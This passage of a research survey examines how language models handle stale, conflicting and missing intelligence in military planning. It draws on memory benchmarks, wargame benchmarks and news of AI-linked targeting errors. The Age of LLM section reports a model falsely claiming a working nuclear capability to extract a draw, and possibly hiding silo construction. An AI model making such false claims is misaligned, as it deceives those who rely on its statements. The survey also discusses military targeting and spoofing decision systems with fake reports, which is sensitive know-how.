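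The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* says that CNN relied on four unnamed people familiar with the episode. They told CNN that armed service members were preparing to board the ship and that military aircraft were already in the air. Officials then looked more closely at the intelligence, found that an analyst had produced it with the help of a chatbot that had misidentified the cargo, and called off the operation. One source called the report "entirely false". CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product, and neither the Pentagon nor the special operations command involved responded to its questions. AFP's *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* notes that CNN did not specify what the ship was actually carrying.

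The retellings differ on who combined the secret and open intelligence. According to the Indian Express, the analyst gave the chatbot a mixture of secret signals intelligence and open information, including details from the ship's manifest. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* reports that the chatbot combined the two itself. If that version is right, the analyst may not have known which evidence the conclusion rested on. In both versions, the analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report.

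The chatbot may have misread a clear manifest, and these accounts don't show that it had two contradictory reports and chose the wrong one. The case matters here because a planning model further along would have received a document in the usual format, with no sign that its main claim came from a chatbot. If other headquarters had copied that claim into their own summaries, the model would have received several documents that agreed, and the experiments on repetition suggest that it would have favored them over a single accurate report.

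The officials avoided the mistake by asking how the report had been produced. A source grade should prompt readers to ask the same question, but it can do so only if it covers every step from the observation to the written report. A chatbot's inference from signals intelligence would not merit an A grade, even if the intelligence itself were completely reliable.

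## What models do when reports are late or out of date

WARBENCH did not test delayed reports, so it can't show how outdated information harms a battle plan. The closest evidence comes from personal assistants with outdated memories, everyday decisions that need to change after later news, and a wargame that penalizes slow models.

### Three delays

Information can become outdated in three ways. A report can arrive late, like the scout's three-hour-old tank count. A report can arrive on time but stay in the planner's memory after the situation has changed. Or the model can take so long to answer that the enemy moves in the meantime.

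The enemy keeps moving during all three delays, so they add up. In the two-road example, the decay formula implies that the company should stop acting on the patrol's report once it is about 1 hour 49 minutes old. If the report spends an hour on the radio and 45 minutes in a file, and drafting takes another ten minutes, it is 1 hour 55 minutes old and too old to act on, although none of the delays alone would exceed the limit.

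The remedies differ, however. A timestamp lets the planner discount a late report. A person or system has to connect an outdated memory with later news. If the model answers too slowly, the remedy is a faster model or a simpler question.

### An old fact next to its correction

An old fact can mislead a model even when the correction is in the same prompt. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026) gave two Qwen models numbered statements and told them that higher numbers were newer and replaced lower ones. One statement gives Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, and a later one gives Thomas Kyd, the right answer under the test's rules.

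Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B answered 74 questions under two conditions, with four statements to read for each question. When the statements were the newest fact and three unrelated ones, both models answered every question correctly. When the old fact replaced one of the unrelated statements, Qwen2.5-7B got 44.6 percent right and Qwen3-14B got 87.8 percent, and every wrong answer was the outdated one.

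The age of the information may not fully explain these errors. The old values often matched what the models had learned in training and the new ones contradicted it, so the models may have given the familiar answer instead of the current one. In the experiments on conflicting sources, small models mostly handled timestamps well. Poikarayil and colleagues suggest using unfamiliar names to separate the effects of age and familiarity, which would be easy in a military test because the units can be fictional.

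Giving the model more evidence also lowered its accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B got 45 of 100 questions right when the search tool could pass along 64 tokens (words or word fragments) of evidence, but 32 when it could pass along 512, even though the newest statement was included every time. A headquarters that adds background to a prompt to be safe could therefore make an outdated report more dangerous.

### Noticing that a memory is out of date

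New information often makes an earlier report out of date without explicitly correcting it. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an assistant about cycling to work every day and months later mentions a broken leg. The second message doesn't mention cycling, but the assistant should stop planning bike commutes. The benchmark has 400 such scenarios on more than 100 everyday topics, with the two relevant conversations placed in a history of up to 150,000 tokens.

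Some scenarios change a single fact, such as when a user who lived in Seattle signs a lease in Portland. In others, a change to one fact makes another out of date, as when a user who bikes to work breaks a leg. On a battlefield, a report of heavy rain upstream might invalidate last night's report that trucks can ford the river, even though the new report doesn't mention trucks or the ford.

Each scenario has three queries, 1,200 in total. The first is a direct question about whether the old fact still holds. The second assumes that it does, as in a request for a maintenance plan for the bike the user rides every day. The third mentions neither the old fact nor the new one, as in a request for a commute plan for the week, so the model has to use the new information unprompted.

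In the table, the first figure in each pair is for changes to the same fact and the second is for changes that cancel a dependent fact. CUPMEM is a memory method that Chao and colleagues built.

| System | Recognises the change | Rejects the outdated assumption | Acts on the new fact | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% / 69% | 30% / 14% | 71% / 55% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76% / 42% | 4% / 3.5% | 39% / 23% | 31.3% |
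| GPT-5.4 | 35% / 9% | 2% / 2% | 29% / 17% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 30% / 9.5% | 0% / 0% | 11% / 1.5% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o mini with CUPMEM | 91% / 89% | 78% / 75% | 32% / 43% | 68.0% |

Models often recognised a change when asked about it but did not adapt their advice to it. Qwen3.5-27B recognised 76 percent of the simpler changes but adapted its advice to 39 percent of them. Changes that cancelled a dependent fact were harder for nearly every system.

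The plain models did worst when the question itself contained the outdated fact, and commanders often ask such questions. For example, a commander might ask which company should cross first, given that the ford is passable, when it no longer is. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best plain model in the test, would probably have answered as if the ford were still passable.

Some of the lost points may be unavoidable. In one of Chao and colleagues' examples, a user who has settled into life in Portland later mentions finding a bark scorpion in a boot, driven indoors by dry heat. The model is expected to infer that the user has moved, but a user on a desert holiday could have written the same message. An ideal planner would lower its confidence in Portland and perhaps ask the user. Most scenarios may be clearer than this one, since experts reviewed and edited them all.

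The failures come more from how information is handled once found than from failing to find it. Chao and colleagues looked inside LightMem, the best of the existing memory tools they tested. It retrieved the new information for 77.5 percent of the direct questions, but more than half of those answers were still wrong. When a new message arrived, LightMem found the related old entry 60.5 percent of the time but marked only 3.3 percent of those entries as needing an update, so the rest stayed in memory alongside the new information.

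### Tracking which facts depend on which

CUPMEM is designed to deal with outdated memories when new information arrives, before anyone asks a question. It files each memory under a category such as health or routine. When a new message comes in, a language model identifies which facts it changes and which other categories the change might affect. It then reviews the old entries in the affected categories and decides whether to keep each one, retire it, replace it or mark the current state as unknown. Later answers can rely only on entries that are still active. If a question assumes a retired fact, the system blocks the assumption.

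With GPT-4o mini as the base model in both cases, CUPMEM raised the overall score from 8.7 to 68.0 percent. Most of the gain came from recognising changes and rejecting old assumptions. CUPMEM still scored well below plain Gemini 3.1 Pro on acting on the new fact, so the most important part of the problem for a planner remains. Chao and colleagues designed both the test and the method, although they fixed the categories before the evaluation.

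*PACMI* makes the dependencies explicit. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, store memories as a graph, with links that record which memory supports a claim and which decision uses the claim. Applied to the river crossing, the graph might contain this chain:

south bridge intact → tanks can cross in the south → Second Company attacks over the south bridge

If a patrol reports that the middle span is gone, a language model identifies the first entry, the bridge report, as the one the news replaces. Fixed rules then follow the links between entries and mark the bridge report as superseded, the claim about tanks as needing verification, and the attack order as a historical record only. An unrelated report about the north bridge stays active, even though its wording is similar. Nothing is deleted, so the staff can still find out why it chose the south bridge.

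PACMI, which keeps the old entries, answered every question about the past correctly, while a rival method that rewrote memories in place answered 42 percent correctly. An army investigating a failed attack would need those records.

In a test with 100 cases and 300 questions, PACMI answered 99 percent correctly, compared with 90 percent for the best alternative. The whole difference came from the 100 questions that assumed an outdated fact, on which PACMI scored 97 percent and the alternative 71 percent. Removing PACMI's separate check for false assumptions raised its errors on those questions from 3 to 50. Removing the step that follows the links raised total errors only from 3 to 11, which could be chance (p = 0.057).

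The links had a small effect partly because each case had only six old memories and the model saw five entries at a time, so it could usually work out the consequences without them. A headquarters with thousands of reports might gain more. But all the links in the test came from human annotations, and a real system would have to find them. Wang and colleagues have not yet tested how well the method works when links are missing or wrong.

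If planners list the assumptions behind each task, a military plan already records many of the links between facts and the tasks that depend on them. Software could use these lists to flag every task that relies on a bridge as soon as someone reports the bridge destroyed. The check for false assumptions takes up to one extra model call per question, which a staff could easily handle.

### News that arrives after the decision

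A plan that was right when the commander approved it can be wrong by the time the troops carry it out. *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action* (Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat, 2026) studies this problem with invented everyday decisions. In one, an assistant picks a restaurant at 13:05 for dinner at 20:30. At 18:40, the grid operator announces that a substation will shut down at 19:50. The notice doesn't name the restaurant, but the substation supplies the restaurant's district.

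Six timestamps are recorded for each decision: when the evidence was written, when it was last verified, when the model decided, when it becomes too late to change the decision, when the user acts, and when the outcome is known. The age of the evidence when the user acts is the time from verification to decision plus the time from decision to action, and better intelligence can shorten only the first of these.

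If a fact changes at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance that it survives from decision to action is at most

e^(−λ × hours until action)

however fresh it was when the model decided. For a plan that needs several independent facts, the rates add up. If a plan relies on five facts, each with a rate of 0.05 per hour, and starts three hours after approval, the chance that all five still hold is at most e^(−0.75), or 47 percent. For a single such fact it would be 86 percent. This limit is stricter than the decay formula for the two roads, in which the ambush can move away and come back.

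Beyond this point, only news that arrives after the decision can help, and it has to reach the right decision in time. The proposed solution is a decision ledger, a stored list of open decisions. Each entry holds the chosen option, the alternatives, the relevant times, the evidence and background facts such as other names for a place. A search program sends incoming news to the three open decisions it matches best. At the deadline for changes, the model rereads the entry along with the news and keeps or changes its choice.

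The search works better if the model writes watch conditions when it makes a decision. These are three to eight descriptions of events that would spoil the plan, and they name everything the plan depends on. For the restaurant, one condition would mention a power cut at the substation. For an attack over the south bridge, the conditions might cover damage to the bridge, fire from the hill above it and a rise in the river upstream.

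The hardest test had 128 decisions, half of which needed to change. Some of the decisive news referred to a place by another name or mentioned only something the place relied on. The test also included 96 misleading notices about things that appeared in a decision's background file but didn't matter to the user.

| How news reaches a decision | Decisive news delivered | Misleading notices delivered | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3-235B | Ministral 8B |
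|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No news | 0% | 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Match the decision's text | 62% | 17 | 78.9% | 60.2% | 55.5% |
| Match all background facts | 100% | 89 | 93.0% | 61.7% | 54.7% |
| Match watch conditions | 92% | 20 | 91.4% | 64.1% | 61.7% |
| Send everything | 100% | 96 | 91.4% | 56.2% | 56.2% |

Claude did almost equally well with the last three methods. The two weaker models did best with watch conditions, because irrelevant news often made them change a good decision. Watch conditions also save money. In a related test, sending everything took about 8,100 input tokens per decision, while routing by text took about 2,000. The model also has to write the watch conditions, but only once per decision.

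Merimi and colleagues split accuracy into parts that testers can measure separately:

accuracy = (1 − π) × *K* + π × [ρ × *S* + (1 − ρ) × *L*]

Here π is the share of decisions that should change, and *K* is the share of the other decisions that the model rightly keeps. ρ is the chance that decisive news arrives before a decision that should change, *S* is the chance that the model changes the decision after seeing the news, and *L* is the chance that it changes the decision without seeing the news. Suppose half the decisions should change (π = 0.5) and 92 percent of the decisive news arrives (ρ = 0.92). The model always changes the decision when it sees the news (*S* = 1), never does so otherwise (*L* = 0), and keeps 90 percent of the decisions that should stand (*K* = 0.90). Accuracy is then 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.92 = 0.91. The formula helps a headquarters see whether a stale plan came from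 poor delivery of news or from the model's poor judgement.

Weaker models also misjudged when a change would take effect. In another condition, each model received only news related to its decision. Ministral 8B and Qwen3-235B abandoned every plan when the disruption would end before the activity began, while Claude kept them all. Each model faced only 16 such cases. The equivalent military mistake would be to cancel a 16:00 crossing because engineers are closing the bridge until 14:00.

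In this hardest test, models acted on decisive news in at least 90 percent of cases once they received it. That is reassuring for everyday plans such as dinner but risky in war, because the ledger treats all news as true. An enemy who guessed the watch conditions could get an attack cancelled with one fake report about the bridge. A military ledger would therefore need to include a source check before a decision is reopened. It would also have to handle plans that troops have half carried out, because a company that has already crossed the river can't simply switch to another bridge.

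### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, US missiles hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* puts the dead at more than 150, including at least 123 children, while Iranian state media gave a higher toll. It cites a Bloomberg investigation in which more than two dozen current and former US officials blamed outdated intelligence, among other failures.

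The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. By about 2017 it had its own walls and entrances, and images from 2018 showed a football field. An analyst recorded changes to the site in 2019, but in a system separate from the main targeting database, which still listed the location as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility. In the decision ledger, this counts as decisive information that existed for seven years but never reached the decision-maker.

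A warning that data is old helps only if the people or programs that receive it act on it. CNN's sources, as relayed by Aydogan (2026) in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, said that the system also had built-in alerts calling for fresh checks on old target data, and that commanders set them aside. *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, from Straight Arrow News, reports that two sources attributed this to "expediency" and that US officials neither confirmed nor denied the report.

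The New York Times reported that planners used imagery about seven years old that did not show the school, but CNN's sources said much of the intelligence was more than ten years old. CNN's older date fits better with the 2018 images of the football field.

Officials told Bloomberg that some staff at US Central Command trusted the Maven Smart System too much and expected it to catch outdated or contradictory intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that there is no evidence Maven malfunctioned or chose the target on its own, and that Palantir later built tools to recheck the intelligence behind a target.

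The reported findings concern Maven as a whole and don't establish what part, if any, a language model played. Claude reportedly helped generate and rank targets in Maven during the same first 24 hours, so a model may have handled the school's record. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reported that an independent investigation, which could settle the question, had begun in March but had not yet released its results.

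### When the model itself is slow

A model that thinks longer may produce a better plan, but the situation may change before the plan is ready. *Beyond Scaling* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this trade-off with STAR, a wargame based on the Chinese epic *Romance of the Three Kingdoms*. Two models command identical forces on a map of hexagons, and each sees only what its own units can see. The game waits for each model in turn-based play but keeps running while they think in real-time play.

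The difference is clearest in two pairs of related models. In each pair, the "Thinking" version reasons explicitly and the "Instruct" version answers directly. The ratings work like chess ratings, with extra credit for winning quickly and with few losses.

| Model | Turn-based rating | Real-time rating |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 1206 | 843 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 835 | 915 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 1006 | 972 |
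| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 877 | 1157 |

Kimi-K2-Thinking won every turn-based match but came seventeenth of eighteen in real time. The two modes included partly different models, so ratings can't be compared directly between them. But within each mode the related models faced the same opponents, and in both pairs the model that ranked higher in turn-based play ranked lower in real time.

Old information is only part of the reason, because a slower model also has fewer chances to act. In a separate comparison, Qwen3-30B-Instruct made 492 moves per game and the Thinking version made 95. STAR doesn't separate the two effects. Explicit reasoning doesn't always make a model too slow, because speed also depends on the computers that run it. GLM-4.6, which ran on fast infrastructure, came first in real-time play and fourth in turn-based play.

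In WARBENCH's time-pressure test, the three small models averaged 27 to 31 seconds per answer at full precision, and almost none of their answers met the five-second limit. Compressing the models cut this to between 17 and 20 seconds, but fewer than 15 percent of the answers arrived in time. Compression also made the plans worse. Phi-3 Mini became about a third faster, but its decision quality fell from 0.22 to 0.12.

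Whether a 30-second wait matters depends on the decision. In the two-road example, waiting 31 seconds for an answer lowers the value of the patrol's report by about 0.0006, while an hour's radio delay lowers it by 0.06. A company choosing a road can wait for the better model, but a crew with a drone diving at it doesn't have 30 seconds, and even five may be too long.

### A delay test for battle plans

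A proper test would use a simulated battle in which the enemy keeps moving and the software logs every position. Testers could then give the model reports that are zero, one, two or three hours old when it makes its decision. The scenario description should also include how reliable the sources are and how often the enemy moves.

The two-road example shows what the results might look like:

| Age of report | Ideal planner | Treats every report as fresh | Always holds |
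|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | Go, 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 1 hour | Go, 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| 2 hours | Hold, 0.70 | 0.692 | 0.70 |
| 3 hours | Hold, 0.70 | 0.654 | 0.70 |
| Average | 0.735 | 0.721 | 0.70 |

The model should plan from each report twice, once with the timestamp and once without. Without timestamps, going every time is the best choice if all four ages are equally likely. With timestamps, going every time is a reasoning error that lowers the average result by 0.014. Chance could obscure a difference that small, so testers should score each choice by its expected result, which they can calculate, rather than by whether the company happened to meet the ambush.

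Evaluators could also change only a report's timestamp. If a sighting's age should affect the plan, but the model writes the same plan whether the sighting is marked 06:00 or 08:55, it is ignoring the age.

Another case would set age against reliability. Suppose the patrol and the less reliable drone operator disagree about the ambush again, but only the drone operator's report is fresh. The ideal planner follows the patrol until the patrol's report is about 20 minutes old, then holds. It still considers the patrol more likely to be right until that report is almost five hours old, and after that it leans towards the drone operator. A model that always trusts the newest report would wrongly favour the drone operator from the start, while one that always trusts the best source would still favour the patrol at the end. Because holding is the best choice for most of that time, testers would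 need to ask for a probability as well as a plan.

The test should cover outdated memory separately. The model could receive a report that trucks can ford the river, then a later one about heavy rain upstream. Testers could then borrow the three kinds of question from *STALE*: ask whether trucks can still cross, ask which should cross first, and request a supply plan without mentioning the ford.

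Testers could measure how much slow answers affect results by having the model write one order and running it twice, once starting when the model received the reports and once starting when it finished writing. The order is the same in both runs, so any average difference in the results comes from the time the model took to answer.

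## Tests in which the situation unfolds over many turns

Most of the military tests so far give every model the same file of reports and ask for one answer. In a real battle, a headquarters partly decides what information it receives. If it sends its only patrol to the north bridge, it gets no report on the south one.

When the planner chooses where to look, a gap it could easily have filled counts as a reasoning loss, unlike in WARBENCH, where no planner can recover a sentence the testers deleted. An early mistake can also keep the planner from getting the information that would correct it. A planner that wrongly decides the west road is clear may stop flying drones over it, and then nothing warns the company before it drives into an ambush there.

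The value of scouting is also hard to judge one step at a time. Suppose the company in the two-road example has no patrol report, only a drone operator who is right 60 percent of the time. Holding is worth 0.70, so the company should go only if the operator's reports are more than 70 percent likely to be right. Two reports that agree are 69 percent likely to be right and three that agree are 77 percent likely, so the company needs three that agree. If the flights use no time or resources and their errors are independent, three of them raise the expected result by 0.02, although the first two alone add nothing. A planner that launches a flight only if that flight alone could change its decision would therefore never launch the first.

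### Age of LLM

In *Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026), language models play a turn-based war game against each other on a 13-by-7-square board. Each player starts with a base, builds mines for credits and uranium, and buys drones, tanks, fighters and anti-aircraft missiles. A player can win by destroying the enemy base with tanks or by launching a nuclear bomb, which requires 25 uranium, a finished silo and a scout's sighting of the enemy base.

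Players see only the squares near their own units and buildings. An enemy unit vanishes from the display when it leaves that range. An enemy building stays on the display, marked with the turn when the player last saw it. The enemy's uranium is always hidden, and a launch is secret until the bomb goes off.

Each turn, a model can take up to three actions, such as moving a tank or building a mine. An illegal action uses up one of the three. The model can also send a short message that the opponent reads on its next turn. It can also propose a ceasefire or a draw, or demand surrender.

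Fifteen models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, played 54 matches and took 5,258 actions. Matches lasted about 18 turns on average. Nuclear launches decided 46 matches, tanks four and surrender demands three, and one match ended in an agreed draw. GPT-5.5 won all seven of its matches, but a model with a true win rate of about 60 percent could do that by luck. The models played 3 to 15 matches each against different opponents, and the rules changed along the way, so Ricci treats the ranking as preliminary.

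The test makes little use of memory, because the software calls the model afresh each turn and gives it only the current view, the results of its last turn and recent messages. The model has no record of a tank it was shown three turns ago unless it mentioned the tank in a message, which the enemy would also have read. Even an ideal planner would lose information under this setup.

### Inferring beliefs from illegal moves

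Ricci didn't ask the models what they believed about the enemy, but inferred it from the 295 actions that the game rejected:

| Reason for rejection | Actions |
|---|---|
| The square is outside the player's field of view | 101 |
| The unit doesn't exist or isn't the player's own | 55 |
| The square holds no valid enemy target | 14 |
| Other errors, such as moving too far | 125 |

The first three rows make up about 58 percent of the total. Ricci classes them as failures to track a partly hidden board, and so treats a model's rate of illegal actions as a measure of how well it tracks the situation.

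This measure is ingenious but imprecise. According to the game's instructions, if a player moves a scout away and then tries to build on a square that only the scout could see, the game rejects the build. That error falls in the largest category, but it concerns the order of the player's own actions and isn't evidence of what the player believes about the enemy. Many false beliefs also lead to legal moves. For example, a model that wrongly infers that the enemy's tanks are in the north can legally send its whole force there.

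Across the 15 models, those with fewer illegal actions tended to earn more points, but the correlation was weak and could be due to chance (r = −0.35, p = 0.20). Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate of illegal actions, 1.1 percent, but lost three of its five matches, while GPT-5.5 had a rate of 5.6 percent and never lost.

A more direct test would be to ask the model how likely it is that the enemy has a working silo. Testers could check the answer against the replays, which store the whole board and each player's view for every turn. Ricci suggests tracking the gap between stated beliefs and the true board in this way. Testers would also need to compare each answer with the ideal planner's estimate from the same view, because some errors would be unavoidable.

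### What the game logs add to a written plan

In addition to the intended actions found in a written plan, a log shows the information the model had at the time, what it did next and the messages it sent to its opponent.

In all 46 nuclear matches, for example, the loser never launched a bomb of its own. Ricci attributes this mostly to the rules rather than to a failure of deterrence, because launches are secret and the loser had no sign that a bomb was coming. From the final result alone, nobody could tell whether the loser lacked information or made a bad choice.

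Ricci also used the logs to compare what models said with what they did. Models announced their tanks 41 percent of the time when they built them, but mentioned anything nuclear only 14 percent of the time when they built a silo, often writing about their economy instead. They may have been hiding the silo or just left it out of an optional message. The counts come from keyword lists, which can miss indirect hints.

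Threats and boasts were almost useless for judging which side was losing. Near the end of a match, they appeared in 28 percent of the eventual loser's messages and 27 percent of the winner's. By Bayes' rule, such a message multiplies the odds that its sender is losing by only 1.02, so an ideal planner would ignore it.

The only agreed draw followed a false claim. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote that it had 25 uranium and a working silo, and offered GLM 5.2 a draw as the alternative to defeat. It actually had 24 uranium, one short of what it needed. GLM, which had 11, found the claim credible and accepted. This was probably a good choice, since DeepSeek was close to a launch anyway, but GLM acted on a report it couldn't check.

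The logs are less informative about whether models scout on their own initiative, because the prompt used during data collection advised players to scout early with a drone. The models built 251 drones, but they may have built some of them because of this advice.

### Scouting, fighting and following orders

*From Winning to Understanding*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, scores several of these skills separately. Six models command armies in 30-minute matches of the real-time strategy game Red Alert. The models issue broad orders at intervals, and software carries out every model's orders in the same way, so no model loses because it steers individual tanks badly.

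The benchmark records the winner, how much of the map each side can see, how the sides' combat losses compare and how each side's economy grows. It also gives the models human instructions, such as to surround the enemy or keep fragile units at the back, and checks whether they comply. No model was best at everything. Weaknesses included poor scouting, inefficient combat and following orders only in part.

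A headquarters benefits from knowing which of these weaknesses a model has. A commander can make up for poor scouting by ordering more patrols, but only if the model follows orders reliably.

Map coverage is a rough measure of scouting, because a player can see most of the map and still miss the valley where the enemy is gathering. In a full match, skills such as scouting and fighting also affect each other, since an army that fights badly loses its scouts and then sees less. *RTSGameBench* (2026) includes short scenarios that each focus on one strategic demand, which makes it easier to tell where a failure started.

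### TowerMind and fog that scouts can't clear

*TowerMind* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues) uses a simpler game, in which enemies advance in waves along fixed roads and the player builds towers to stop them. A cloud drifts across the map at random, hiding everything under it and stopping friendly units there from fighting. Scouts can't clear the cloud, so the player has to remember or infer what is beneath it. To help with this, the prompt includes the last three observations and actions.

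On a scale where random play scores 0 and human experts score 1, based on five experts, the best model averaged 0.42 over five levels. No model scored above 0.16 on the hardest level. The models included GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are old now, so the gap with human experts may have narrowed.

The clearest failure was unrelated to fog. On two levels, the models consistently built towers on sites too far from the roads to ever hit an enemy, although the prompt contained all the numbers they needed to rule those sites out. Wang, Zhou and colleagues report no games without the cloud, so we can't tell how much of the gap between the models and the experts comes from missing information.

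TowerMind also gives a reason not to rely on the rate of illegal actions to measure how well a model plays. When GPT-4.1 received a screenshot along with the text, its average score rose from 0.33 to 0.42, even though its share of valid actions fell from 0.86 to 0.75 of the experts' level.

### CivBench and the information nobody asked for

*CivBench* (Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) has language models play Civilization VI, a strategy game that can last more than 300 turns. The model plays through 76 software tools, some that carry out actions and some that return information. It sees only the information it requests, while a human player notices much of the same information on the screen without trying.

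A rival in Civilization can win peacefully, for example through scientific progress, so a player has to track how close the others are to winning. In *CivBench*, the instructions recommended checking this every 20 turns, but the models checked only every 30 to 75 turns. In 8 of 20 defeats that a check would have revealed in advance, the model did not check during the last 20 turns. An earlier abstract of the paper gives this number as seven instead of eight.

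Infrequent checking is enough to explain this. If a model checks every *n* turns and the game ends at a random point between checks, the chance that it did not check in the last 20 turns is 1 − 20/*n*. That is 33 percent for checks every 30 turns and 73 percent for checks every 75. The observed 40 percent matches a check about every 33 turns. The figures therefore suggest that models checked too seldom throughout the game, not that they checked less as defeat approached.

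More checks might not have prevented those losses, because 20 turns may be too late to stop a rival. Andrews and colleagues don't claim that more checking leads to more wins. The models they tested won only 3 of 23 games, too few to compare the four model families.

The same failure could easily occur in a headquarters when the decisive fact is stored in a separate database, as it was before the Minab strike. The remedy may be to deliver relevant news automatically, as the decision ledger does, instead of relying on questions.

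### Stating a plan and not carrying it out

CivBench also measures how often models do what they said they would do. The models keep a diary that includes their plans for the next few turns. A language model helps to extract concrete commitments from it and to label whether the player carried out each one within ten turns, and humans check a part of this work. The score is

(commitments carried out + 0.5 × commitments partly carried out) / all commitments

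If a model makes ten commitments, carries out five and partly carries out two, it scores (5 + 1)/10 = 60 percent. The averages for the model families ranged from 48.2 to 65.8 percent.

A low score can reflect a sensible change of plan, such as when an army calls off an attack on a village after finding it empty. Andrews and colleagues acknowledge that the score can't distinguish this from a forgotten promise. Testers could separate the two by checking whether the model learned anything relevant between the promise and the deadline. For this check, they could use the turn-by-turn records and the models' full message histories, which Wilkinson (2026) publicly released in *civ6-mcp*.

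Other evidence suggests that models often fail to act on information they have. In the grid experiment described earlier, a model correctly reported a wall and then walked into it. Epoch AI gave three recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, a guide to the card game Earthborne Rangers containing all the advice an expert player could think of. With the guide, they met only 2 to 3.5 more of the game's 21 objectives than without it, and stayed far below the expert's 20. Adding more doctrine to a planning model's prompt may therefore help less than expected.

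An army that approves a model's plan and then lets the same model issue the orders therefore needs a person or software to check the orders against the plan.

### Forecasting a real war as it unfolds

In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested five models on news from a real conflict, which is less tidy than the information in games. They chose 11 moments in the first week of the 2026 Middle East conflict, from 27 February to 6 March, and wrote 42 questions whose answers they could later check, such as whether Iran would retaliate and whether gas prices would rise. The models' training ended before the war began, so the outcome wasn't in their training data.

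At each moment, the models received only articles that 12 news outlets had published before it. Li, Li and Zhou deliberately left in repetition, noise and conflicting reports. By the last moment they had collected 1,787 articles, far more than would fit in the prompt, so the software dropped the oldest.

Each model gave a probability *p* for each event. With *y* equal to 1 if the event had happened by the time of writing and 0 otherwise, the score is

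1 − average of |*p* − *y*|

| Subject of the questions | Average score |
|---|---|
| Economic shocks, such as oil prices and gas supply | 0.79 |
| Outbreak of the war, such as strikes and retaliation | 0.74 |
| Crossing of thresholds, such as new countries joining or the use of ground forces | 0.67 |
| Political signals, such as a new leader or an offer of talks | 0.67 |
| All questions | 0.72 |

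Li, Li and Zhou conclude that models are better at tracing economic consequences than at judging ambiguous intentions. When asked whether Britain would join the war directly, Gemini 3.1 Flash answered that this was fairly likely, partly because opposition politicians were loudly demanding it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave more weight to the fact that the Royal Navy had no warships in the Gulf.

A score of 0.67 is modest, however, because a forecaster who always answers 50 percent gets 0.50. The formula also rewards overconfidence. If an event has a 70 percent chance, a forecast of 70 percent scores 0.58 on average, while a forecast of 100 percent scores 0.70. Some economic questions were probably easier, such as whether attacks on oil tankers could make oil prices volatile. Li, Li and Zhou rely mainly on reading the models' arguments and don't regard the study as a conventional benchmark.

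One quoted answer also casts some doubt on the cut-off dates. In that answer, set on 28 February, Claude discusses Mojtaba Khamenei's appointment as Iran's supreme leader, which the study's timeline places on 3 March. Claude may have been given a later article, or early reports may have named him before the official date.

The study tests geopolitical judgement rather than tactics. The models did not decide where to send a company or a drone, and their answers did not change what they read next. They also answered each question separately, without seeing their earlier answers. The study shows how forecasts shift as news accumulates, but not whether a model can recover from its own mistake.

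### How far the results carry over to real planning

Game software records who won and where every hidden tank stood, so testers don't need a model judge to decide whether a plan was good. They can also run the same position again with a different model.

But the games leave out much of what makes war difficult. In Age of LLM, every legal attack on a unit destroys it, and tanks never break down or get lost. The display is accurate, and only the opponent's messages can be false. The games therefore test missing information and scouting fairly well but hardly test how models handle contradictory reports. The news study uses realistic reports, but the model doesn't make any moves in it.

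The opponents are limited too. TowerMind's enemies follow fixed roads, CivBench uses the game's built-in players, and Age of LLM has models play each other. None of these tests includes a human commander who has studied a model's habits and tries to exploit them.

Some failures may also come from the interface. CivBench's models might watch their rivals closely if information about them appeared automatically on each turn. Andrews and colleagues have not isolated such effects, but testing a version of the game with this change would largely isolate them. If the models then reacted in time, a headquarters could fix the problem with automatic alerts. If they still ignored the warning, the headquarters would need a better model.

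The wargame questions from Yin and colleagues are closer to military practice, but the model answers each one separately, so they don't test how it plans when its own poor scouting has left it short of information.

The specific strategies and rankings are the least likely results to carry over to other settings. Nuclear launches dominated Age of LLM partly because of the rules, and STAR showed that a ranking can change when the game no longer pauses for slow models. Models' failure to seek out important information is more likely to carry over, because it appeared in CivBench and a similar weakness appeared in MA-Bench, which uses military documents and a very different task.

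No published study appears to have checked whether models that do well in these games also write better battle plans. Ricci suggests a similar comparison between Age of LLM and other tasks. Researchers could have the same 15 models plan the WARBENCH scenarios and compare the scores, but with so few models, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.51 to be statistically significant at the 5 percent level. They would learn more by giving one model many short battles, changing only how much it can scout, and measuring how its plans change.

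## How collapse in multi-step reasoning is measured

A battle plan depends on a series of smaller conclusions. Before sending tanks over the south bridge, a planner has to work out that the bridge is standing, that it can carry a tank and that the tanks can reach it before dark. Testers can look for a breakdown in this reasoning by scoring the finished plan, by checking each conclusion, or by lengthening the task until the model fails too often and recording the longest version it could still manage.

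A model can score well on one of these measurements and badly on another. It may get 19 of 20 conclusions right and still write a useless plan because its one mistake concerns the bridge that the plan depends on. It may also reason badly and pick the right crossing by luck.

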